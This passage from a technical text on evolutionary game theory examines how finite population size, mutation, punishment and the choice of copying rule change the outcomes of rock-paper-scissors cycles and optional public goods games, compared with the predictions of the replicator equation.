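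Claussen and Traulsen define the critical population size as the size at which the two effects cancel when averaged over all compositions. For the Moran process under weak selection it is

$$M_c=2+\frac{42}{w(1-s)}.$$

With $w=0.1$ and $s=0.5$, this gives $2+42/0.05=842$. Below 842 players, the average drift leads to the edges, although the replicator equation predicts lasting coexistence. For pairwise copying, the critical size is $21/(w(1-s))$, or 420 in the same example. The same $w$ makes selection twice as strong under pairwise copying because both players' payoffs affect each comparison, whereas only the reproducing individual's payoff matters in the Moran process.

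Coexistence becomes safer gradually as the population grows, with no sudden change at the critical size. In the example with pairwise copying, the two effects balance on a ring around the even mixture, and coexistence is safer when this ring is smaller. A strategy's share on the ring swings between roughly 8% and 59% with 420 players, and between 25% and 41% with 4,200.

The critical size goes to infinity as $s$ approaches 1. In a game with closed orbits, nothing pulls the population towards the mixture, so no population is large enough to protect it. The time until the first strategy disappears therefore depends on $M$ in three different ways.

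| Loser's loss | Replicator equation | Time until the first strategy disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $s<1$ | spirals into the mixture | grows exponentially with $M$ |
| $s=1$ | closed orbits | grows in proportion to $M$ |
| $s>1$ | spirals out to the edges | grows like $\log M$ |

Schütt and Claussen found the first two patterns and suspected that the time for $s>1$ was also proportional to $M$, but shorter. Simulations over a wider range of sizes fit logarithmic growth better. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, studied a cycle of this kind between defenders of democratic institutions, disruptors, and a public that penalises the defenders for confronting anyone. The median time until one strategy disappeared was 28 units of the equation's time with 1,000 players and 66 with 100,000, so making the population a hundred times larger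 little more than doubled it.

Real cycles can fall on either side of $s=1$. Claussen and Traulsen cite experiments that put the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards on the stable side and competing strains of *E. coli* in mixed cultures on the unstable side. With the lizards' payoffs and strong selection, the critical population size can be as low as about 20.

### The optional game with 200 players

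Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, simulated the optional game itself with $M=200$, $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=\sigma=1$. Each player starts with one of the three strategies at random. A generation then runs as follows:

1. Five players, drawn at random, form a group and play. This happens 2,000 times, so each player receives 50 invitations on average.
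2. Each player adds up all the payoffs from the generation.
3. Forty players compare their total with that of another random player. If the other earned more, they copy it with probability 0.005 times the difference.

An advantage of 1 per invitation therefore leads to copying about a quarter of the time. Because players add up about 50 payoffs, the chance outcome of a single group matters little. The oscillations still grew until only one strategy remained, usually loners. Masuda attributes the loners' survival to their being relatively stronger than the other two strategies at such values of $r$.

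Hauert and colleagues had earlier simulated 5,000 players, who kept oscillating. This is compatible with the result for 200 players. If the time that cycles persist grows in proportion to $M$, they should persist 25 times as long with 5,000 players, and a simulation of ordinary length can end before any strategy is lost. According to EvoLudo's tutorial, all trajectories in finite populations under the replicator dynamics spiral outwards to a uniform state.

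Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups*, varied the population size from 16 to 10,000 players. In each step of their simulation, two random players each play a single game in a separate random group, and one of them may then copy the other by the Fermi rule. With 10,000 players, groups of five, $r=3.5$ and $w=1$, three runs went through wide cycles for different lengths of time before ending with only defectors.

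One set of simulations used groups of eight and $w=1$, with 10,000 runs for each combination of $r$ and population size, across five population sizes up to 4,096. Every run ended with a single strategy within 100,000 units of time. The cycles lasted longer in larger populations. From 1,024 to 4,096 players, the longest average time to a uniform state rose about tenfold and the number of cycles about threefold.

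A tenfold rise is more than the fourfold rise that closed orbits would give, probably because these players do not follow the replicator equation. They compare payoffs from one game and copy by a nonlinear rule, so the interior point need not be neutral. At $w=10$ and $r=2.5$, a population of 10,000 settled into a mixture with small fluctuations, whereas the replicator equation has closed orbits there. EvoLudo's tutorial reports a similar dependence on the rule. If players always copy anyone who earned more, a finite population often approaches a weakly attracting cycle on which all three strategies persist. If they switch to the best reply to the current population, finite size has little effect.

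### Which strategy is left

Loners do not always win, because the winner depends on which strategy disappears first. Defectors beat cooperators, loners beat defectors, and cooperators beat loners. So if loners disappear first, defectors take over. If cooperators disappear first, loners take over, and if defectors disappear first, cooperators usually do.

A strategy that is rare at the interior point tends to disappear first. With $c=\sigma=1$, defectors are almost absent at that point when $r$ is just above 2, and loners when $r$ is just below $N$. Cooperators should therefore often win at low $r$ and defectors at high $r$. Stock and colleagues found this pattern with groups of four and 8,192 players. Cooperators were the most likely survivors for $r$ between 2 and about 2.5, and defectors for $r$ between about 2.5 and 4. In larger groups, all three strategies had a real chance of winning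 over a wide range of $r$.

The same logic applies to Topaz's simulations of a different game. The penalising public, which beats the defenders, disappeared first in 74% of runs with 1,000 players, and defenders took over the population in 73%. When the three strategies are equivalent, chance decides which one wins. Adami and colleagues simulated such a game with 1,024 players and a loss twice as large as the gain, and the run they show ended with scissors.

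### Players who revise at different rates

In the simulations above, all players have the same copying rate. Masuda also ran simulations in which each player's rate was drawn at random from a range around the same average, extending either 40% or 80% to each side. In the optional game with 200 players, the oscillations typically lasted longer with the narrower range than with equal rates, and were more stable still with the wider range.

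His theory covers rock-paper-scissors with two types of players, fast and slow, who play with everyone and can copy anyone. In the zero-sum game, the even mixture is neutral if both types revise at the same rate and attracting if the rates differ. The terms that cause the attraction contain the square of the difference between the rates, so a small difference has little effect. Fast players are always further along the cycle, so slow players still use a strategy while fast players are abandoning it. This keeps the population more evenly mixed than if everyone moved together. Slow players are not necessarily worse off, because in cyclic competition the best strategy soon becomes a bad one.

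The theory assumes that players sometimes copy someone who did worse, which the simulated players never did. It also predicts that the oscillations die out, but in the simulations they continued at moderate size. Masuda names the copying rule and the small population among the possible causes.

Unequal rates can preserve all three strategies even in a mildly unstable game. With a payoff of 0.9 for winning and −1 for losing, two strategies soon died out in a population of 200 equally fast players. The narrower range of rates only delayed this in most runs, but with the wider range all three strategies coexisted with high probability.

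Masuda could not stabilise some models of repeated games and of reputation with this method, in simulations of 200 to 1,000 players. In these models, the cycle passes so close to one edge that a strategy nearly dies out each time around. Unequal rates dampen the swings but do not move the interior point, so if that point lies close to an edge, even a small fluctuation eliminates a strategy. In the optional game, the interior point is too close to an edge when $r$ is near 2 or near $N$, but not at Masuda's $r=3$.

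### Other ways to keep a strategy in reserve

Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, split the population of the optional game into two parts. Players from both parts can meet in the same groups, but they copy only players from their own part. For $N=7$, $r=4$ and $\sigma=c=1$, with 70% of players in one part, solutions of the replicator equations can settle at a mixture of strategies, follow closed orbits or spiral out to the edges, depending on the starting point. The solutions settle only if neither part starts with almost everyone using the same strategy.

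Copying within parts does not produce more cooperation, since the overall shares at the resting point are the same as in Hauert and colleagues' original game. It does replace the cycle with a steady mixture, but this benefit is doubtful in a finite population. The model has two new conserved quantities, which measure how differently the two parts are composed. For example, the ratio of cooperators to defectors in one part, divided by the same ratio in the other, never changes. As with the closed orbits, nothing restores these quantities after a random change, so noise should slowly carry a finite population out of the region where it settles into a steady mixture. Bousseyroux and colleagues solved only the equations for large populations, so this prediction remains untested.

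Dormancy pulls the population towards the mixture. *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues, 2026) models rock-paper-scissors among organisms such as plants with long-lived seeds, where an individual may inherit its type from a generation long past. Without dormancy, one type took over after about 150 generations in a medium-sized population and after fewer than 50 in a small one. With dormancy, all three types survived the 250 generations simulated. In the paper's equations for large populations, any exchange between active and dormant individuals makes the neutral point attracting. The dormant stock lags behind the active population, much as Masuda's slow players lag behind the fast ones, and it can also bring back a type that has vanished from the active population.

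Environmental noise can stabilise the mixture. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) adds it to the replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors and finds that it can make the neutral mixture attracting. Simulations show the same effect. Demographic noise, which comes from individual acts of copying, has the opposite effect because it scatters a population around its orbit without changing the average direction of selection.

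### Rare mutation

Mutation also brings lost strategies back. Topaz let each updating player adopt a random strategy with probability $\mu$. With 1,000 players, disruptors returned from below 10% to a majority every 14 units of time on average at $\mu=10^{-2}$, every 92 units at $10^{-4}$ and every 519 units at $10^{-5}$. When mutations are rarer, the population stays uniform for longer before one introduces a strategy that can replace the current one.

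If $\mu$ is far below $1/M^2$, the population is almost always uniform, as in the game with two strategies. Traulsen and Hauert use this to reduce the optional game to a chain with three states: all cooperators (C), all defectors (D) and all loners (L). They assume very strong selection under the Fermi rule, so players always copy someone who earned more, never copy someone who earned less, and copy with probability $1/2$ when payoffs are equal. Each mutant adopts one of the two missing strategies with equal probability.

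| State | Mutant | What follows | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | defector | earns more than the cooperators | 1 |
| C | loner | earns less than the cooperators | 0 |
| D | cooperator | earns less than the defectors | 0 |
| D | loner | earns σ where the others earn nothing | 1 |
| L | cooperator | ties while alone, earns more once there are two | 1/2 |
| L | defector | ties while alone, earns less once there are two | 0 |

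Payoffs tie in state L because a lone participant also receives σ. The first change is therefore equally likely to remove the cooperator or to add a second one. Two cooperators sometimes meet and earn $(r-1)c$, which is more than σ, and from then on they cannot lose to the loners. Two defectors who meet earn nothing, so their number falls back to one, and eventually the last one disappears too.

Multiplying each chance by the probability 1/2 of that mutant gives the moves from one state to the next. C changes to D with probability 1/2 per mutation, D changes to L with probability 1/2, and L changes to C with probability 1/4. In the long run, let $P_C$, $P_D$ and $P_L$ be the shares of time spent in the three states. The flow into each state must equal the flow out of it, so

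$$\tfrac12P_C=\tfrac12P_D=\tfrac14P_L,\qquad P_C+P_D+P_L=1.$$

The solution is $P_C=P_D=\tfrac14$ and $P_L=\tfrac12$. A population of cooperators or of defectors lasts for two mutations on average. A population of loners lasts for four, because half of the cooperator mutants that could replace it die out by chance. Without loners, the same population would consist of defectors almost all the time.

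The chain reproduces the replicator equation's main result, that the option to stay out repeatedly restores cooperation without making it permanent. It does not reproduce the interior point, the sizes of the orbits or the speed of the cycle. With $M=100$ and one mutation per million updates, a full round takes eight mutations, or 80,000 units of time, compared with about 18 for the equation's small orbits at $N=5$ and $r=3$.

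The loners' share in the chain also doesn't depend on the multiplier $r$. With $N=5$ and $c=\sigma=1$, their share at the replicator equation's interior point falls from 66% at $r=2.5$ to 20% at $r=4$, while the chain gives 50% for both. The two agree closely only around $r=3$. Below $r=2$ they disagree on whether cooperation persists. With $r=1.8$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the equation allows only a brief burst of cooperation before the population returns to loners. In the chain, cooperators still make up the whole population a quarter of the time, because they spread when there are no defectors, and a new defector can appear only by mutation.

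The simple fractions also depend on very strong selection. With $w=1$, $M=100$, $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=\sigma=1$, a single defector takes over a population of cooperators 35% of the time, as in the game without loners. By the same fixation formula, a single loner takes over a population of defectors 63% of the time, and a single cooperator takes over a population of loners 13% of the time. The population then spends 24% of its time with cooperators, 13% with defectors and 63% with loners. With 1,000 players, the loners' share rises to about 82%, because the first few cooperators in a large population of loners are rarely in the same group and usually die out by chance before they benefit from cooperating.

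## Punishers in finite populations

A punisher contributes to the pool and also pays to penalise players who do not. In games with punishers, the replicator equation's predictions can be wrong even for large populations. In the optional game with rare mutation, punishers come to dominate, and their dominance grows with population size, although under the equation they can never increase relative to cooperators. In a second model, cooperators take over populations of any size from starting points where the equation predicts that defectors win.

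### Peer and institutional punishment

Under peer punishment, each punisher fines every defector in the group $\beta$ after the game and pays $\gamma$ for each fine. Under institutional punishment, punishers pay in advance for an institution that fines defectors, so they pay even when nobody defects.

Let $z$ be the share of punishers, and $x$ and $y$ the shares of cooperators and defectors. With peer punishment and compulsory participation, the expected payoffs satisfy

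$$F_P=F_C-\gamma(N-1)\,y,\qquad F_C-F_D=\beta(N-1)\,z-c\left(1-\frac rN\right).$$

For $N=5$, $r=3$, $c=\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.3$, cooperators earn more than defectors when punishers exceed 10% of the population. Cooperators also earn $1.2y$ more than punishers, because they benefit from punishment without carrying it out. This gap closes as defectors disappear, since punishers with nobody to punish behave like cooperators.

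Punishers and cooperators earn the same when there are no defectors, which makes the outcome sensitive to noise. Every mixture of the two is a resting point of the replicator equation, and mixtures with more than 10% punishers resist defectors. But chance copying moves the mixture back and forth, with nothing to restore it, and each stray defector slightly lowers the punishers' payoff. Once the punishers' share falls below 10%, the next defector spreads. Hauert and colleagues conclude in *The Dynamics of Public Goods* that random shocks eventually lead the compulsory game to full defection.

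Small changes to the model can break the tie in favor of either punishers or cooperators. In one variant from the same paper, contributors occasionally defect when they know that nobody else in the group punishes. Punishers then earn slightly more than cooperators even without defectors, and nearly every starting point leads to a population of all punishers or all defectors. In another variant, players copy anyone who earned more, however small the difference. Cooperators then displace punishers at full speed when only a few defectors remain, and with the parameters shown, every mixed population goes straight to defection.

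### The optional game with peer punishers

Loners let a population escape full defection. Traulsen and Hauert add punishers to their chain for cooperators, defectors and loners in the optional game, again assuming rare mutation and very strong selection. The following mutants can take over.

| Population | Mutant | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | defector | 1 |
| Cooperators | punisher | $1/M$ |
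| Defectors | loner | 1 |
| Loners | cooperator | 1/2 |
| Loners | punisher | 1/2 |
| Punishers | cooperator | $1/M$ |

A single punisher among cooperators, or a single cooperator among punishers, takes over with the neutral probability $1/M$ because the two strategies earn the same payoff. A single defector among punishers is fined by everyone else in its group and disappears. A single loner among punishers also disappears because it misses the gains from the pool.

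Each of the three missing strategies is equally likely to be the next mutant, so all the chances carry the same factor 1/3, which cancels. Let $P_C$, $P_D$, $P_L$ and $P_P$ be the long-run shares of time in the four uniform states. Equating the flows into and out of the defector, loner and punisher states gives

$$P_C=P_D,\qquad P_D=P_L,\qquad \tfrac12P_L+\tfrac1MP_C=\tfrac1MP_P.$$

The last equation yields $P_P=(1+M/2)\,P_C$. Since the four shares add up to 1,

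$$P_C=P_D=P_L=\frac{2}{8+M},\qquad P_P=\frac{2+M}{8+M}.$$

A population of 100 players consists of punishers 94% of the time and of each other strategy less than 2% of the time. With 1,000 players, it consists of punishers 99.4% of the time. A uniform population of any other strategy lasts about three mutations. A population of $M$ punishers lasts $3M$ mutations on average, because it can end only when a cooperator takes over by chance.

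The replicator equation gives no such prediction. Dividing the punishers' share by the cooperators' share gives a ratio that changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac zx=F_P-F_C=-\gamma(N-1)\,y.$$

The ratio of punishers to cooperators therefore never rises, whatever the share of loners. If enough punishers are present at the start, defectors vanish and a mixture of punishers and cooperators remains. Otherwise defectors persist, the ratio falls towards zero, and the population approaches the endless cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners. Traulsen and Hauert call the replicator equation unsuitable for drawing clear-cut conclusions here, because the end state depends on the starting point and a little noise can change the dynamics substantially.

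Punishers succeed in a finite population because cooperators can be completely absent. If a punisher arises by mutation when everyone is a loner, there are no cooperators to undercut it. Under the replicator equation, cooperators never disappear entirely, so punishers never get this opportunity. The opportunity remains in larger finite populations, as long as mutations become rarer as the population grows.

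Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, simulated the game with 100 players and a mutation probability of 0.001, well above the range the calculation strictly requires. After initial oscillations, punishers usually dominated. Occasionally cooperators replaced them by chance and defectors followed, but the punishers returned after further oscillations. When participation was compulsory, defectors took over in the long run even if everyone started as a punisher.

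### How the result depends on imitation and mutation

The 94% figure assumes that players never copy someone with a lower payoff. With weaker selection, the fitter strategy is less certain to take over, so the population takes longer to leave the other three states, while its chance of leaving the punisher state by neutral drift is still $1/M$. Under the Fermi rule with $w=1$ and expected payoffs, the punishers' share is 86%. Under the Moran process with $w=0.249$, Hauert and colleagues calculated 72% for punishers, 14% for cooperators, 9% for loners and 5% for defectors. In this case, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators only 8% of the time.

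When selection is very weak and participation is compulsory, cooperators, defectors and punishers have almost equal long-run shares. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) studies this case with a multiplier that varies with the number of contributors. The multiplier affects the long-run shares only through its values in groups where everyone cooperates or everyone punishes. Under weak selection, the shares depend on the payoff difference summed over all group compositions, and the returns from intermediate groups cancel in that sum.

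Hauert and colleagues found that a large mutation rate can reverse the result for the compulsory game, so that punishers prevail. They explain that mutation supplies a steady stream of defectors, which keeps the punishers active and stops cooperators from undermining them. When mutation is rare, punishing cooperators who don't punish makes little difference, since punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom present together. Punishing loners as well lowers the punishers' share from 72% to 40%, because the first punishers then spread less easily among loners.

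The outcome also depends on which mutations are likely. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, made mutations from loner to any other strategy rarer than the rest, as if loners were reluctant to risk playing. Repeating the balance of flows with this change shows that a population of 100 spends most of its time as loners if these mutations are more than 53 times rarer. At 100 times rarer, it spends 65% of its time as loners and 33% as punishers. The threshold grows in proportion to the population size $M$.

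The set of available strategies is also an assumption. In the basic model, only contributors can punish, and they can punish only defectors. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compared this set of four strategies with two larger ones, for 100 players and $w=1$. With nine strategies, which let any participant punish any other, cooperation was about as common as with four. With 24 strategies, which also let loners punish and be punished, cooperation collapsed. One of the added strategies defects and punishes loners, which prevents loners from replacing defectors.

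### Loners who affect the pool

The standard model assumes that loners don't affect the players they leave behind. But someone who switches to private health care may relieve the public system, and an expert who leaves a group takes knowledge away. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) let each loner in a group add a fixed amount to the pool or subtract it. They used the Fermi rule and rare mutations. The table shows some of their results for $r=3$ and $w=1$.

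| Loner's payoff $\sigma$ | Each loner's effect on the pool | Most common state | Punishers' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | punishers | 86% |
| 1 | +1 | punishers | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | loners | 13% |
| 0.5 | none | punishers | 86% |
| 0.5 | +1 | defectors | 0% |

Harmful loners make it hard for contributors to get started. In a group of five with three loners, two contributors share a pool of $6-3=3$ and earn 0.5 each, half of what a loner earns in the third row. Helpful loners can instead benefit defectors. In a group of five with two loners, each of the three defectors receives two thirds of a unit without contributing, more than the 0.5 a loner earns in this case. Loners can then enter a population of defectors but can hardly take it over, so they no longer provide a way out of defection.

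Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 random parameter sets. When loners had a negative payoff, punishers were almost absent in the vast majority of cases. Loners cannot break up a population of defectors unless they earn more than defectors earn among themselves.

### An institution that needs a minimum number of punishers

Ishikawa and Fontanari study institutional punishment in a compulsory others-only game, without mutation. Their groups are large, with $N=50$, because they regard institutions as a feature of communities. The institution works in a group only if at least $K_m=10$ of its members are punishers. The strategies then have the following costs:

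- Cooperators pay the contribution $c$ and, if the institution works, a small fine $\alpha\beta$ for not supporting it.
- Defectors pay only the full fine $\beta$, and only if the institution works.
- Punishers pay $c$ and a fee $\gamma$. Once there are more than $K_m$ of them, they split the total bill $\gamma K_m$ equally.

The fines do not grow with the number of punishers, which avoids the excessive penalties of some earlier models. Because cooperators have not paid the fee, the institution can identify them even when there are no defectors. Punishers and cooperators therefore no longer have exactly equal payoffs.

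The simulations use $c=1$, $r=2$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=1.5$. Players compare single-game payoffs using Fontanari's proportional rule, so the replicator equation is again the limit for large $M$.

When everyone is a punisher, each pays $1.5\times10/50=0.3$ to the institution. With $\alpha=0.2$, a cooperator would save this 0.3 but pay a fine of 0.6, and a defector would save 1.3 but pay a fine of 3, so full punishment is stable. Full defection is also stable, because a few scattered punishers cannot set up an institution. A line through the state space separates the starting points that lead to full punishment from those that lead to full defection.

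Starting with more cooperators can put the population on the wrong side of this line. With 25% punishers, the equation leads to full punishment if 10% of players cooperate and to full defection if 30% do. Without defectors, a punisher's share of the cost is $0.3/z$, which is below the cooperators' fine of 0.6 only if punishers are in the majority. If there are too many cooperators, punishers are in the minority once most defectors have gone. Cooperators then displace them, the institution fails and the remaining defectors spread.

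Simulations with 10,000 players followed the equation closely from both of these starting points. Ishikawa and Fontanari then started four runs with 11.052% cooperators, almost exactly on the dividing line. Two ended with only punishers, one with only cooperators and one with only defectors. From the dividing line, the equation leads to an unstable state with half punishers and half cooperators, so small random deviations determine the outcome. The cooperators' win is the most surprising, since a population of only cooperators is not a stable state of the equation. It happened because the share of defectors fell so low that the last ones could die out by chance.

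### Cooperators who win by starting rare

The effect is much stronger when cooperators pay a lower fine. With $\alpha=0.05$ the fine is 0.15, half of what each punisher pays even when everyone punishes. Cooperators then displace punishers, and under the replicator equation every mixture of the three strategies ends in full defection. Yet in simulations that started with 50% punishers, cooperators often took over, and did so more reliably the rarer they were at the start.

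The path explains why:

1. At the start, nearly every group has enough punishers, so defectors pay the full fine and their share falls quickly.
2. Cooperators earn slightly more than punishers and slowly replace them. Defectors continue to decline in the meantime.
3. When punishers make up less than about a fifth of the population, the institution stops working in many groups and defecting pays again.

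In an infinite population, some defectors always survive until the third stage. In a finite one, they have probably died out if their share has fallen far below $1/M$. With fewer initial cooperators, the second stage lasts longer and the share of defectors falls lower. For large groups, the equations give a lowest share of about 0.2% (some 20 players in a population of 10,000) if 30% of players cooperate at the start. If only 5% do, the lowest share is on the order of one in ten million.

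Ishikawa and Fontanari found that cooperators were virtually certain to take over if their initial share was

$$x(0)=0.2\,M^{-0.15},$$

whatever the population size. This is 10% of a population of 100, 5% of 10,000 and 2.5% of a million. The initial share of punishers must also be high enough. Below a threshold, cooperators have no chance against defectors.

This result is consistent with the infinite-population limit. For any fixed initial share of cooperators, defectors win once the population is large enough, as the replicator equation predicts. The theorem that the equation holds over a bounded time also assumes that the starting point stays fixed as $M$ grows. Here the starting point moves towards a population without cooperators as $M$ grows. The equation predicts that punishers win from that limiting point and that defectors win from nearby points with a few cooperators. Cooperators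 win in the finite populations along this sequence, which the equation predicts in neither case.

### Finite-size scaling

No simple formula gives the fixation probabilities with three strategies, so the claim about every population size relies on finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics. Researchers simulate systems of several sizes and look for a way to rescale the variables so that all the results fall on a single curve. If they succeed, they can use the curve to predict results for other sizes.

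Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated six population sizes from 100 to 20,000, with 10,000 runs for each setting. They plotted the probability that cooperators take over as a function of the initial share of cooperators, $x(0)$. In larger populations, the probability dropped to zero at a smaller initial share. When they plotted it against $x(0)\,M^{0.15}$ instead, the curves coincided. Cooperators are nearly certain to win when this product is 0.2, which gives the rule above. When they divided the average time to fixation by $M^{0.1}$, the results for very large populations also fell on one curve.

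Because the exponent is small, a population must be about a hundred times larger to halve the initial share at which cooperators stop winning. This is because, near full punishment, defectors disappear about eleven times as fast as cooperators spread: their payoff disadvantage is 1.7, while the cooperators' advantage is only 0.15. Halving the initial share of cooperators lengthens the second stage by one doubling time of the cooperators, during which the defectors' share can fall by a further factor of up to about 2,500.

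The simulations cannot determine the exponent precisely, because $M^{0.15}$ changes by a factor of only 2.2 between 100 and 20,000 players. For extremely large populations, the same rates imply an exponent of about $0.15/1.7\approx0.09$. The share at which cooperators stop winning then shrinks more slowly than $0.2\,M^{-0.15}$, so cooperators still win from the starting points given by the rule.

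Mutation would undo this outcome, because a single new defector can invade a population of cooperators of any size. Ishikawa and Fontanari therefore do not regard the scenario as a robust way to maintain cooperation.

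## What players must know about payoffs

The replicator equation contains expected payoffs, but this does not mean that players must know them. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018), in *An Introduction to ABED*, a guide to their simulation software, note that most evolutionary models assume players do, because it makes the mathematics easier. Players could know their expected payoffs if everyone played everyone else, if they knew the population's composition and could do the calculation, or if a central source announced the figures. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, add that without one of these it seems unrealistic for all players to share the same expectations.

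If the probability of copying another player is linear in the payoff difference, players need to know only their own payoff and the other player's, each from a single game, for the replicator equation to hold. Other copying rules are more sensitive to what players know, and some allow strategies to survive that the equation eliminates.

### Four amounts of knowledge

The table lists four levels of knowledge about the population, from most to least. Except under the Moran process, players also know their own payoff or can work it out.

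| What is known | A rule that uses it | Equation for the basic game in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| The composition of the whole population | Best response: switch to whatever pays most against it | $dx/dt=-x$ if $r<N$ |
| The average payoff of each strategy | Moran process | Adjusted replicator equation |
| The average payoff of one other player | Proportional copying | Replicator equation |
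| One other player's payoff from a single game | Proportional copying | Replicator equation, at the same speed |

Best responders calculate which action earns them more instead of copying others. In the basic game, the net cost of contributing is $c(1-r/N)$ whatever the others do, so a player who knows $r$, $N$ and $c$ needs no information about the population. Every cooperator who reconsiders defects, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 12% in 1.4 units of time. The same fall takes 14 units under proportional copying in the example with $N=5$, $r=3$ and $c=1$. Best responders also start defecting in a population of cooperators without having seen anyone defect, which players who only copy cannot do.

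Once players can stay out of the game, their best choice depends on how many loners and defectors there are. According to EvoLudo, best responders who start with a large share of defectors first all become loners, and then cooperators occasionally appear and lead the population to the interior mixture of cooperators, defectors and loners.

In a small population, better information can reverse the outcome. With 10 players, groups of five and $r=6$, copying spreads defection even though each contribution raises the contributor's own payoff. A best responder contributes because it considers what it would itself earn after switching. Izquierdo and colleagues note this difference between testing a strategy and observing someone who already uses it, and add that it is usually minor unless the population is small.

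### Why one game each is enough

In the same example with half the population cooperating, a random cooperator earns more than a random defector from another group 36% of the time. Each cooperating co-player adds 0.6 to a player's payoff, and cooperating has a net cost of 0.4, so the cooperator earns more exactly when it has more cooperating co-players than the defector. The two have equal numbers in 70 of 256 equally likely cases. By symmetry, the cooperator has more in half of the remaining 186, which is 93 of 256.

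A cooperator who is ahead leads by 0.50 on average, whereas a defector who is ahead leads by 0.92. Proportional copying weights each comparison by its size, which gives

$$0.363\times0.503-0.637\times0.915=-0.4.$$

This is exactly the difference between the expected payoffs, which no player has to know. The earlier derivation by Traulsen and colleagues assumes that players first play against the whole population and then compare their average payoffs, an assumption Fontanari calls too restrictive and unnecessary.

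Players do need a rough idea of the largest possible payoff difference, $\Delta$, because they divide by it. If they used too small a number and treated every result above 1 as a probability of 1, large differences would count for too little and the rule would no longer be linear.

Comparing payoffs from single games also makes the process noisier. In the example, players switch strategy at a total rate of 0.036 per player per unit of time when they compare expected payoffs, and 0.068 when they compare payoffs from single games. The net flow is the same, but the variance of the random changes nearly doubles.

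Izquierdo and colleagues show how much the number of games played before each revision can matter in rock-paper-scissors, a two-player game. They simulated 500 players, with equal gains and losses, in two versions that have the same replicator equation. When everyone played everyone before each revision, 84 of 100 runs were still cycling after 1,000 units of time. When each player played once, 85 of 100 runs had ended with a single strategy.

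### When luck decides what spreads

When players always copy whoever earned more, a strategy's spread depends on how often it is ahead, regardless of the margin. Suppose strategy A pays 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, while strategy B always pays 1. A earns 2 on average, twice as much as B, but is ahead by 9 in only 20% of cases and behind by 1 in the other 80%. Under proportional copying, the net pull towards A is $(0.2\times9-0.8\times1)/9=0.11$, so A spreads. When players always copy the higher earner, it is $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, so B spreads.

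The Fermi rule can do either. Its net pull towards A is

$$0.2\tanh(4.5w)-0.8\tanh(0.5w),$$

which is positive when the selection strength $w$ is below about 0.5 and negative above it. With weak selection the S-shaped curve is nearly straight over the whole range of payoffs. With strong selection it is so steep that only the sign of the difference counts.

In the basic public goods game, chance differences in payoffs affect only how fast defection spreads. When players can instead stay out as loners and take a safe payoff, chance can also affect which strategy spreads, because joining may earn more on average but less most of the time. Suppose 10% of players cooperate and nearly all others defect, with $N=5$, $r=3$, $c=1$ and a loner's payoff of $\sigma=0.2$. A defector expects $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, so proportional copying spreads defection at the expense of the few loners. But 66% of the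 time, a defector has no cooperating co-player and earns nothing, so players who copy whoever earned more tend to become loners.

The rule can also move a stable mixture. In the Hawk–Dove game with the payoffs that Roca and colleagues use, two doves earn 3 each, two hawks earn nothing, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 1. Under the replicator equation, the population settles at two thirds hawks. If players instead compare payoffs from a single game each, a hawk earns more than a dove exactly when the hawk met a dove. Copying whoever earned more therefore leads to one half hawks, for any payoffs with the same ranking. The shift can be much smaller in a public goods game. With groups of five and a multiplier that falls from 8 to 4, the share of cooperators rises only from 37.5% to about 39%.

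Playing more games before each comparison reduces the effect of luck. The table shows this reduction for the running example with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The last two columns give the cooperators' rate of decline divided by $x(1-x)$.

| Games each player averages | Cooperator ahead | Pull under proportional copying | Pull when players copy whoever earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
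| 1 | 36% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.14 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.14 | 1.00 |

After about 20 games, realised payoffs work as well as expected ones under any of these rules. Far more games are needed when the two strategies earn nearly the same. At $r=4.5$ the expected difference is only 0.1 and payoffs vary more by chance, so the same reliability takes about 36 times as many games. Strategy A overtakes B after far fewer games. Players who copy whoever has the higher total spread B if they compare totals over three games or fewer, and A if they compare totals over four or more.

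### Few games between revisions

In all these examples, every player has played before anyone revises. Roca and colleagues study what happens when most have not. Their model has $M$ players and two strategies, and it repeats the following steps:

1. Random pairs play a two-player game, one pair after another, $s$ times in all. Players add up what they earn.
2. One player reproduces with a probability proportional to its total, and its offspring replaces a random player.
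3. All totals return to zero.

In the slow-selection limit, where $s$ is very large, each strategy's total is close to its expected value, and the population has the same resting points as under the replicator equation. At the other extreme, $s=1$, only two players have earned anything, and one of them becomes the parent. If they use the same strategy, that strategy gains an offspring whatever the payoff. Payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector. Write $W_{CD}$ for what the cooperator earns in that case and $W_{DC}$ for what the defector earns. For a large population, the formulas of Roca and colleagues reduce to

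$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,\frac{W_{CD}-W_{DC}}{W_{CD}+W_{DC}}.$$

Fast selection favours whichever strategy earns more against the other, regardless of what players of the same strategy earn from each other. In social dilemmas, that strategy is defection.

Roca and colleagues give three examples, all for two players:

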